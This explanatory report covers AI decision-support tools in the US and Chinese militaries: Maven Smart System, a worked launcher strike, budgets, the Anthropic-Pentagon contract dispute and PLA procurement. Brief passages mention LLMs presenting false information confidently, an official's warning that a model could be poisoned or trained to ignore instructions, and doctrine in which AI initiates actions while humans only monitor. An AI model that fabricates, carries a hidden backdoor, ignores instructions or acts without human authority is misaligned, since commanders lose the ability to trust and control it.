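# AI decision-support systems in the American, Chinese and Russian militaries: what is installed, and whether commanders decide faster and better

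## What is an AI decision-support system, and what does it do for a commander?

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data to give a military commander a picture of the situation, a forecast or a recommendation. A person makes the decision. The software is part of command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. The United States, China and Russia are all working to add this software to their militaries.

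Computers helped commanders well before the present interest in AI. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to optimise the transport of troops and supplies (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025). In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to apply machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, to surveillance footage. The programme later produced Maven Smart System, the main US military data and targeting platform. The newest addition is the large language model (LLM), an AI that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans.

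Commanders make decisions at three levels: tactical, operational and strategic. A tactical commander directs units in a single fight. An operational commander runs a campaign across a region and decides, for example, which aircraft fly where on a given day. US staffs have planned those daily sorties on a 72-hour timeline for decades, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At the strategic level, national leaders and their most senior officers decide whether to fight and for what aim. Strategic decisions depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, procedures and people that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders. A software error that wastes a missile at the tactical level could help start a war if it occurred in a strategic warning system.

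Military writers often describe decision-making using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's four-step loop: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means collecting data, and orienting means working out what the data mean. Each action changes the situation, so the steps repeat, and a side that completes them faster can act while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, judge that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), like the US military, is experimenting with AI to speed up and improve this loop.

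The kill chain is the sequence of steps in a strike. The US version has six: find the target, fix it (establish where and what it is), track it, select a weapon and a time, engage, and assess the result. The Pentagon wants to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services and of allies, so that any of them can contribute to any step. It calls this aim Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2).

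### A strike on a missile launcher, step by step

Suppose that an enemy crew drives a truck-mounted ballistic missile out of a shed and intends to fire and leave within half an hour. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes most of the software functions in this fictional case.

A satellite or drone photographs the launcher. Computer vision, which is AI that finds and labels objects in images, video or radar pictures, goes through the footage and puts a yellow box around each possible target on the Maven user's screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The first look is automated because there is too much imagery for people to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the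 company's imagery. Computer vision can fail in places that look different from its training images. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings from pictures of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to recognise launchers in a desert could miss one under snow.

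A single labelled image is weak evidence for a strike. The headquarters may also hold a radar return from the same valley, an intercepted radio call and a week-old report that the shed stores farm machinery. Data fusion means deciding which of these records concern the same object and combining them into one estimate of what it is and where. The software has to put every record into a common format, place it in space and time, match it against the others, and avoid counting a report twice because it arrived by two routes. Before such tools, people did most of this by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In 2024, the copy of Maven used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

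The software can fuse only the data it has access to. CSET studied two possible uses beyond targeting, resupplying Army artillery with ammunition and planning daily air sorties, and concluded that getting the data was a bigger problem in both than writing the software. Much of the necessary information was held by individual units in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

Next the commander wants to know how long the launcher will stay. Software can calculate how far a heavy truck can drive in ten minutes, because that depends on roads and engines. It is harder to predict where the crew means to go, or whether it has noticed the drone, because that depends on human choices that nobody observes directly. Forecasting an opponent's decisions has the weakest technical basis of all the jobs in the chain. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* distinguishes predictions based on physical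 laws, such as the impact point of a ballistic missile, from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Data about combat are also scarce. Probasco and colleagues note that even weather forecasts, which rest on known physics and dense measurement, are reliable only about a week ahead. They add that more data does not reduce some kinds of uncertainty, just as recording a thousand coin tosses establishes that the odds are even but does not help predict the next toss.

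The next step is to choose a weapon. Optimisation software searches the available aircraft, missiles and guns for the combination that scores best on some measure within set limits. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user compares strike options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can propose and rank them. In a simplified example with made-up figures, rocket artillery can hit the launcher in 4 minutes and an aircraft in 12. If the launcher is still there, the artillery has a 70 percent chance of destroying it and the aircraft 90 percent. The forecast gives a 90 percent chance that the launcher is still there after 4 minutes and a 50 percent chance after 12. The chance of success is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the artillery and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the aircraft, so the artillery ranks first. If the 12-minute forecast were above 70 percent, the aircraft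 would rank first. The ranking therefore depends on the forecast, which is the least reliable of these figures, and a commander who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it does.

The measure also reflects a judgement, since it leaves out the people in the farmhouse next door. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a similar case in which the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options from forces already in position, but the only munition at hand has a larger blast radius. The system supplies a new estimate of civilian harm, and the officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. An optimiser can settle this only if someone has already decided how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy a launcher.

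LLMs are used for the parts of the work that involve language. An officer can ask in ordinary English what is known about the launcher's unit. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission. A former technology chief of the Maven programme has also described LLMs that take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time, which might show that launchers leave this shed every third night. Drafting the strike order would be a small further step, though the spokesperson mentioned only summaries and options. LLMs are known to present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, and busy staff may find a well-written paragraph harder to doubt than a computer-vision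 detection.

The commander approves, a user sends the order through the same screen, and drone video shows whether the launcher burned. A person can intervene at every stage but may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin

The software in this example never fires anything, unlike an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon defines as one that selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains how loosely they fit some real drones. Probasco and colleagues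 also exclude the guidance of a missile in its last seconds and the control of drone swarms from decision support, because no human uses the output to make a decision.

US commanders rely on this distinction. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes the view that AI supporting the chain differs critically from AI controlling it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the distinction is falsely reassuring. Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks options, which they attribute to a mistaken belief that such tools leave human judgement intact. The launcher example partly supports their view, because software had picked the objects worth showing and put the weapons in order before the commander looked at the screen. The distinction identifies who gave the order, but it is a poor guide to how much of the decision that person made.

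AI may move from supporting human decisions to initiating actions itself. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine with a new chapter on the future, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

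### What counts as evidence, and who publishes it

A statement that a military "has" an AI system can mean at least five things, and news reports often run them together.

| Grade | Meaning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | A military has asked for the tool | Whether anyone built it |
| Prototyped | A developer has a working version | Whether it works for soldiers |
| On trial | Military users are testing it, for instance in an exercise | Whether units will receive it |
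| Fielded | Operational units have it for regular use | Whether staffs rely on it |
| Used in combat | Forces have used it in operations against an enemy | Whether it improved their decisions |

Maven Smart System reaches the two highest grades. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command uses it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that it helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons in that war. The grades measure how far a tool's adoption has progressed, not its quality, so a bad system can also reach the highest grade.

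Sources on the American systems are plentiful and include budget requests, government audits, officials' speeches, company demonstrations and interviews with people who built the software. Many of these people have an interest in the software's success, and some of the best detail comes from Palantir, which built Maven. However, the only public edition of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018, although the revised version is unclassified. When Breaking Defense asked what the AI activity during the Iran war had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

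The richest source on China is procurement notices. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract commercial bidders. Small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest that many were for prototypes. The notices show what the PLA wanted, sometimes in surprising detail, but not whether a product worked or whether any unit adopted it. They exclude classified projects, and outside readers cannot easily check them because the originals are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

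Russia's systems are the hardest to learn about. Russian officials announce some of them, such as the tactical situational-awareness system Svod in August 2025, but much of the remaining detail comes from Ukraine. The account of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, relies on Ukrainian intelligence, which has access to the battlefield but also an interest in how the drone is portrayed. Even statements of Russian intent can be second-hand. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian passage about AI "eliminating uncertainty" and removing the human factor from decisions, but they cite a 2023 work by Shakirov and name no ministry or doctrine.

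A comparison of the three countries will therefore tend to rank them by how open they are as well as by what they have achieved. China has fought no major war since 1979, so its software could hardly have reached the last grade, however good it was. A lack of public reports is weak evidence that a Russian or Chinese tool does not exist. It is somewhat stronger evidence for an American tool, because the United States has audits and a trade press.

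### The official claim

American officials have said for years that AI decision-support tools let commanders decide faster and with better information. In its 2023 data and AI strategy, the Pentagon promised better and faster decisions, and Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, used nearly the same words about the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded that campaign, said in March 2026 that the tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). The PLA also wants speed, and it hopes that software will make up for what it sees as weak decision-making among its officers.

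Commanders might decide faster without deciding better, or the reverse. Testing whether they decide faster requires measuring the time between two stated events, such as the first image of the launcher and the order to fire. Cooper's remark that AI turns hours or days into seconds applies to particular processes. If sorting the imagery takes seconds and the legal review still takes twenty minutes, the decision takes at least twenty minutes. More strikes per day don't necessarily mean quicker decisions either, since a headquarters can raise the number by handling more targets in parallel.

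Checking whether a tool makes commanders better informed requires comparing what they believed with the facts about whether an object was a launcher, whether it was still there, and who was near it. Officials easily conflate better information with better decisions, but a commander with an accurate picture can still choose badly, or trust a wrong recommendation over a correct report on the same screen. A fair test of decisions would give the same problem to similar commanders with and without the tool, and score their choices.

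Deciding faster can also conflict with deciding better. An analyst can accept the label on the object in the yellow box at once, or spend five minutes checking whether it is a launcher or a decoy, which makes the decision slower but better informed.

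## What has the United States installed?

The United States has put Maven Smart System into every combatant command, the headquarters that direct its forces in a region or for a function such as transport. Most of its other decision-support tools are in development or just entering service. Maven is the best documented of these tools because Palantir and the Pentagon have demonstrated it on video and officials have described it to Congress.

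Project Maven began with a narrower job. In 2017 analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the project's engineers built models to alert them when something of interest appeared. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that May that the models worked but did not solve the problem, because analysts still had to turn between eight disconnected screens. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The wider programme still produces models that detect objects in imagery, and the Smart System displays their detections alongside data from many other sources.

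### Maven, screen by screen

The user starts at a live map, shared by everyone with access, that shows friendly forces, civilian populations and whatever the connected sensors have reported. Before Maven, an analyst might have had to consult several systems that could not exchange data, and sometimes paper printouts from terminals in different places. Central Command's 179 data sources in 2024 included drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Stanley testified that his teams connected new signals-intelligence sources during the war with Iran and met the command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. They also installed small Maven-linked servers with forward units.

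Some of the computer-vision detections on this map come from sources other than Palantir and Project Maven. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which another company's detection software fed its results into the platform. CSIS describes the analyst's check of each label as quick and straightforward, but a quick check may miss a wrong label. Neither CSIS nor Stanley gives a figure for how often users reject a label or how long they look at it, so it is hard to know how much checking takes place.

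Once the analyst has confirmed a label, the software ranks the weapons near the object, as in the launcher example. Maven has information about civilians on the same map, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether the software uses it in the ranking or leaves it for the user to consider. The user orders the strike and checks the damage on the same platform. Stanley said in March 2026 that getting from a detection to a strike used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

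Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The demonstrations are consistent with this, since a person acts at every stage. However, in the demonstrations the sensors work and the targets are labelled correctly, which may not be true in combat.

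### What the language models add

Computer vision deals with pictures, but much of what reaches a headquarters is text. Officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages a day, Terrill reported in Military Times. Maven connects to LLMs through a separate Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which gives Maven users the tools to work with them. Palantir obtains the LLMs from AI companies rather than making them itself.

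CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names several of these tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and analyse them, so an officer could load a week of patrol reports and ask which bridges they mention. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and software. Maven Logic lets people build LLM-based functions without writing code. A staff might build one that extracts place names from every incoming report.

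Before the United States shares intelligence with an ally, an official has to check whether the rules allow that country to see it, which is a slow process. Maven's "machine-assisted disclosure" tool tracks disclosure requests, holds the policies in a library that an LLM can search, and sends approved material to partner networks. The tool affects commanders indirectly, but the effect could be considerable in a coalition, because allied staffs cannot use a report until they have permission to read it.

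The most ambitious use is planning. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Palantir demonstrated similar planned capabilities in 2023. In its scenario, an analyst asked about battlefield conditions in ordinary English, received proposed courses of action and carried part of the plan forward from the same screen. Batir's description suggests that some of these capabilities now exist, but it doesn't establish how good the proposals are.

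### How many people use it

In 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and he attributed the growth to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If the number rose from 20,000 to 100,000 in sixteen months, it doubled about every seven months, a little slower than the six months Palantir claims.

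The official figures do not fully agree. In May 2026 Stanley told Congress that the platform had over 50,000 users and that the department had seen a fourfold increase in users. A fourfold increase from Mazol's January figure of 50,000 would be 200,000. Stanley may have meant a particular group of users or a different starting date, but he did not specify either.

The number of accounts is also a weak measure of reliance on Maven, because a logistics clerk who opens it once a month counts the same as a targeting officer who uses it all day. The Marine Corps has given a more informative figure: about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026. A new licence widened access further on 1 October. Until then, only certain Marine commands could use Maven, and only on the military's Secret-level network. The new licence adds the reserves and lets personnel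 at any echelon of the listed commands open accounts on every network they have clearance for. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, a person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop that this includes the unclassified, secret and top secret versions.

Some of this growth has little to do with choosing targets. The Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley wants to use the platform for supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, and that he said it has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Once a service files its routine reports through Maven, its staffs have to use the platform whether or not it helps them decide anything, so the user count will become even weaker evidence of its effect on decisions.

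Training has had to catch up with the delivery of Maven. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for its trainers in February 2026 and assigned its senior instructors to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, Mike Clowser, the officer in charge of developing the training plan at the Army's mission command centre, says that units are receiving Maven so fast that training must come as quickly as possible. Eight hours is enough to learn how to operate the system but seems short for learning when to distrust a detection.

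### Is Maven a permanent programme yet?

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. The NGA's imagery work, which is part of Project Maven, had already become a programme of record in 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*. Feinberg wanted the whole platform to have this status by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

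Feinberg also changed who runs Maven. Since 2022 the NGA had produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads, paid for the licences and managed the text functions. Feinberg gave the CDAO oversight of the platform, with 30 days to complete the move, and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir. He also asked the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, to consider moving Maven permanently into a new office for CJADC2.

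Stanley warned Congress that programmes of record "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed", and that earlier ones had often delivered software that was obsolete on arrival. Project Maven had succeeded partly by avoiding that system. The Pentagon is therefore betting that it can give Maven stable funding without the slow procedures that usually come with it.

It is unclear whether the change took effect on schedule. In August, eight weeks before the deadline, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, which does not sound like a settled decision. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) also quotes sources who doubted that Maven had moved far beyond fragmented deployments. In late November, nearly two months after the deadline, *Questions about DOD’s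 frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described the programme status as something the leadership had directed. The Pentagon may have completed the paperwork without announcing it, but there was no public confirmation.

DefenseScoop reported in August that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had been appointed Maven's programme director. By November she no longer held the post, according to Vincent's anonymous source, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who did. The CDAO is now called the Super Intelligence Office, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The renaming did not change the office's programmes or mark any technical advance.

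### The money

Palantir's Maven contract has grown in steps, from up to $480 million in 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The government can spend less than the ceiling. Palantir's better-known ten-year agreement with the Army replaced 75 separate contracts and is worth up to $10 billion. The Army calls that figure a maximum and says it implies no specific commitment, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

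Published accounts disagree about how much the Pentagon requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related targeting network, in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. According to CSIS, the budget request for that year includes $2.3 billion for the two. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* gives the same sum as a five-year total, which would average $460 million a year.

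The one-year reading has better support. The title of DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) places the money in a single year. FedScoop's *DOD looks to move beyond ‘fragmented’ CJADC2 deployments with $2B budget request*, a version of the same article, lists more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven and $60 million for a "virtual joint operations center", which the Pentagon declined to describe further. One reason for doubt is that, at $1.5 billion, a single year of Maven would cost more than Palantir's whole contract allows through 2029. Extending licences from the commands to all the services might explain part of such a jump, but the Pentagon would also have to raise the contract's ceiling.

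Congress had not approved the money by November. The government was running on a stopgap funding bill that expires on 11 December, and one analyst expected the defence appropriations to slip to early 2027, according to *This Week in Palantalk*, Banner and Backbone's newsletter on Palantir and the defence industry.

### The other tools

No other American tool has a comparable public record of use. The table gives the highest grade the public evidence supports for each.

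| Tool | Purpose | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | General-purpose chatbots and AI agents for staff work | Fielded |
| Decision Advantage Environment | European Command's adaptation of Maven, meant to replace its older shared map | Fielded, by the Pentagon's account |
| Next Generation Command and Control | The Army's new command system | On trial |
| TITAN | An Army station for intelligence and targeting data | Prototyped, with production under way |
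| Joint Fires Network | Shared targeting data and strike tasks across the services | Prototyped |
| Thunderforge | AI agents for campaign planning | Prototype under contract |

GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added models from OpenAI and xAI. Stanley testified that by May 2026 it had over 1.2 million users, who had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out a task in several steps. The department had trained just over 30,000 people, about one in forty users. Most office uses of a chatbot are not decision support, but Stanley's examples include an agent that gives real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A commander who asks that agent whether a strike is lawful is using it for decision support, and would need to notice if it invented a rule.

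The Joint Fires Network helps American forces coordinate which unit attacks a target. Even if a Navy ship and an Air Force squadron see the same launcher on a shared map, both may attack it unless someone decides which of them will. The network combines targeting data with each unit's assigned tasks in a common format, so that each headquarters knows what the others are doing. The Air Force set up an office to lead the program in October 2025. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026), an Air Force public-affairs article, claims that the network outperforms older ones, but the article is an announcement rather than a test report. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts and budgets, lists no purchases for fiscal 2026 and shows major development work continuing until late in fiscal 2027.

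Thunderforge is meant to help at an earlier stage, when staffs plan a campaign. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced in March 2025 that Scale AI would lead a prototype for the Indo-Pacific and European commands. Stanley did not mention Thunderforge when he described the department's AI projects to Congress in May 2026. He did describe work with European Command on AI agents for decision-making, and said that Indo-Pacific Command was helping to lead a project called Agent Network. Tom's Hardware says the project is meant for AI-driven execution of the kill chain. If that description is accurate, Agent Network would go further than Maven, which currently offers options to a person.

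The Army intends its Next Generation Command and Control to give units a common system for data, maps and orders. The 4th Infantry Division began trying an early version in 2025, and on 5 October 2026 Anduril, a defence technology company, announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the system. Palantir supplies part of its data layer. Both companies also work on TITAN, which entered production at the end of August with orders worth $192 million. The Army expects to receive the first eight production systems over 18 months, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). TITAN will have little effect on ordinary units until those systems arrive.

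In September 2026 the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million for software to replace nine old ammunition-management systems. This purchase may help commanders sooner than more prominent ones. CSET had found that scattered records were the main obstacle to using AI for artillery resupply. Putting the records into one system would remove that obstacle, which a better algorithm could not do.

### What the auditors found

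Maven is supposed to be the centre of CJADC2. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide its investments in CJADC2 and had no way to measure progress against specific goals. The services were duplicating one another's work, and officials knew too little about what others had learned from their experiments, so they could easily repeat the same mistakes.

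Secrecy was one of the obstacles. GAO found that overly restrictive classification significantly hindered the sharing of command data. Even when a sensor detects a threat in time and the network can carry the report, the unit that needs the report may not be cleared to see it. The officials GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution, and the leaders of CJADC2 said such problems were beyond their authority.

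GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide spending and measure progress, set up a way to share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with two of the recommendations and partly agreed with the other. Since then it has relied on Maven to reduce duplication, since fewer commands need to build their own platform if they all work on one. Sharing a platform does not settle who may see which data, and the Pentagon has not published a measure of progress that outsiders could check. When DefenseScoop asked in August 2026 whether all combatant commands could reach the latest technology through Maven, an official did not answer directly.

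Critics also worry that relying on one platform will leave the Pentagon dependent on Palantir for data its headquarters need, and that the company will be hard to replace. The Marine Corps describes Maven as a government-owned platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. Owning the data would make it easier to change suppliers, but staffs would still have to rework their methods for different software.

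### A shortage of computing power

The Iran war increased demand on the computers behind these tools. Stanley reported that the amount of data AI consumed each day rose eightfold. The Pentagon cannot simply rent more commercial capacity, because much of its data is secret. Mazol said in September 2026 that secure computing was one of the department's biggest challenges, and that it could not train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. DefenseScoop's collection of reporting on the platform, *Maven Smart System*, describes computing as a possible "bottleneck" for the spread of AI.

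A headquarters that depends on a data centre thousands of miles away loses its tools when the link fails. Regional centres reduce that risk but are within an enemy's reach. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

The Pentagon's proposed remedy is AI Arsenal, a network of computing sites in three sizes. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to local needs, such as the dialects in intercepted calls in the Middle East. Portable units of up to one megawatt would travel with the forces and analyse drone footage even without a network connection. The portable units matter most to a commander in a fight, because an enemy will try to jam the links. Congress was still considering the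 funding in September. Neither Stanley nor Mazol gave an example of a shortage delaying a decision, so there is stronger evidence that shortages limit expansion than that they caused a failure in the war.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026 the LLM inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was still the only model available there. Installing a model on a classified network takes much more work than opening an account on a public cloud, so the Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude.

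Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while renegotiating a contract from July 2025. Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had previously accepted, restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with language permitting any lawful use. Relations worsened after the US military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive later raised concerns about the operation, which Anthropic denies.

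Officials argued that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier before or after an operation. They also said the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military, or train it to ignore instructions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that crossing the company's two lines would go against American values.

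If both sides agreed that these uses were prohibited, the restrictions would have limited the Pentagon little, and the dispute would have been over who decides where the boundary lies. But the Pentagon's assurance was too strong on autonomous weapons. US policy does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want the limit in a contract, while the Pentagon could reasonably object to giving a private company a veto that could affect an operation, especially a company for which it had no substitute.

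Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, and the formal designation, the first for an American company, followed on 5 March. Hegseth at first forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, then limited the ban to defence work. An internal memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products and allowed exemptions only for critical activities with no viable alternative. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, though this does not show that Claude was running on all of them.

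The military went on using Claude against Iran in the meantime. That seems inconsistent with the memo's claim of an "unacceptable" risk, although it may only show how hard the model was to replace. The deadline also changed. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August and the March memo's 180 days on 2 September, but a further memo in April set a new period, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By mid-September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026).

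Anthropic sued in two courts, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company against the administration's wider restrictions. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to take the case.

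A Pentagon spokesperson has since said that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to supply models on classified networks. Michael has promised that the department will never again depend on a single model. CSIS could not establish which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would run inside Maven. Palantir says its software works with many models, but two LLMs can answer the same question differently from the same reports. Staffs that learned Claude's typical mistakes during the Iran war will have to learn those of its replacement.

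## What is China's military buying, testing and using?

The PLA has asked companies for decision-support tools at every level of command, and some Chinese military institutions are trying out language models. There is much less evidence that any Chinese headquarters relies on such a tool in daily work, and the most specific claims come from a company that sells one.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

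Chinese leaders describe three stages of military modernization. Mechanization adds modern machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI and other new technologies. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA is now working on the last two at the same time, so it is buying AI while still building the networks the AI will need.

Pentagon analysts wrote that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. They judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for this kind of war.

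The PLA's main idea for using AI in a campaign is "multi-domain precision warfare", which its writers began to discuss in 2021. According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a central command would draw on a network of sensors, communications and headquarters to find weak points in the American military system, then bring together forces from every domain to exploit them. For example, an aircraft that relays targeting data to twenty ships might be a better target than any one of the ships. To identify it, a staff would have to combine many kinds of intelligence to learn which units depend on it, and do so before the aircraft lands. The PLA wants AI to do this work so that its commanders can make quick and well-informed decisions, and American officials promise nearly the same for Maven.

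### Why Chinese leaders want software to advise their officers

China's senior leaders are well aware that their forces have not fought for decades, and have never fought with their present weapons and organisation, including the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war. These commands received their first doctrine only in November 2020. The previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999. Officers on at least one revised course at China's National Defence University now have to work through three scenarios in the role of a theatre commander.

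Chinese leaders also doubt the judgement of their officers. Probasco and colleagues think this gives the PLA a stronger reason to want decision support than most militaries have. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its account of the procurement notices that the leadership does not trust its own chain of command and fears being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. A tool that proposes a plan may help an inexperienced officer, but it cannot make an officer loyal. A shared live map would, however, let Beijing watch its commanders more closely.

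The leadership's recent purges have probably made the shortage of experience worse. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study based partly on interviews with foreign military personnel who have dealt with the PLA, found that the purges had removed a significant number of operational commanders. Some of them sat on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. It is unclear whether their replacements are good at fighting or mainly politically reliable.

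Software can't easily make up for weak officers, because an officer who lacks the experience to make a plan will often lack the experience to see what is wrong with one. The officers who most need the advice are therefore also the most exposed to automation bias. The PLA also has no recent combat data of its own to train the software on, so it has to use data from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

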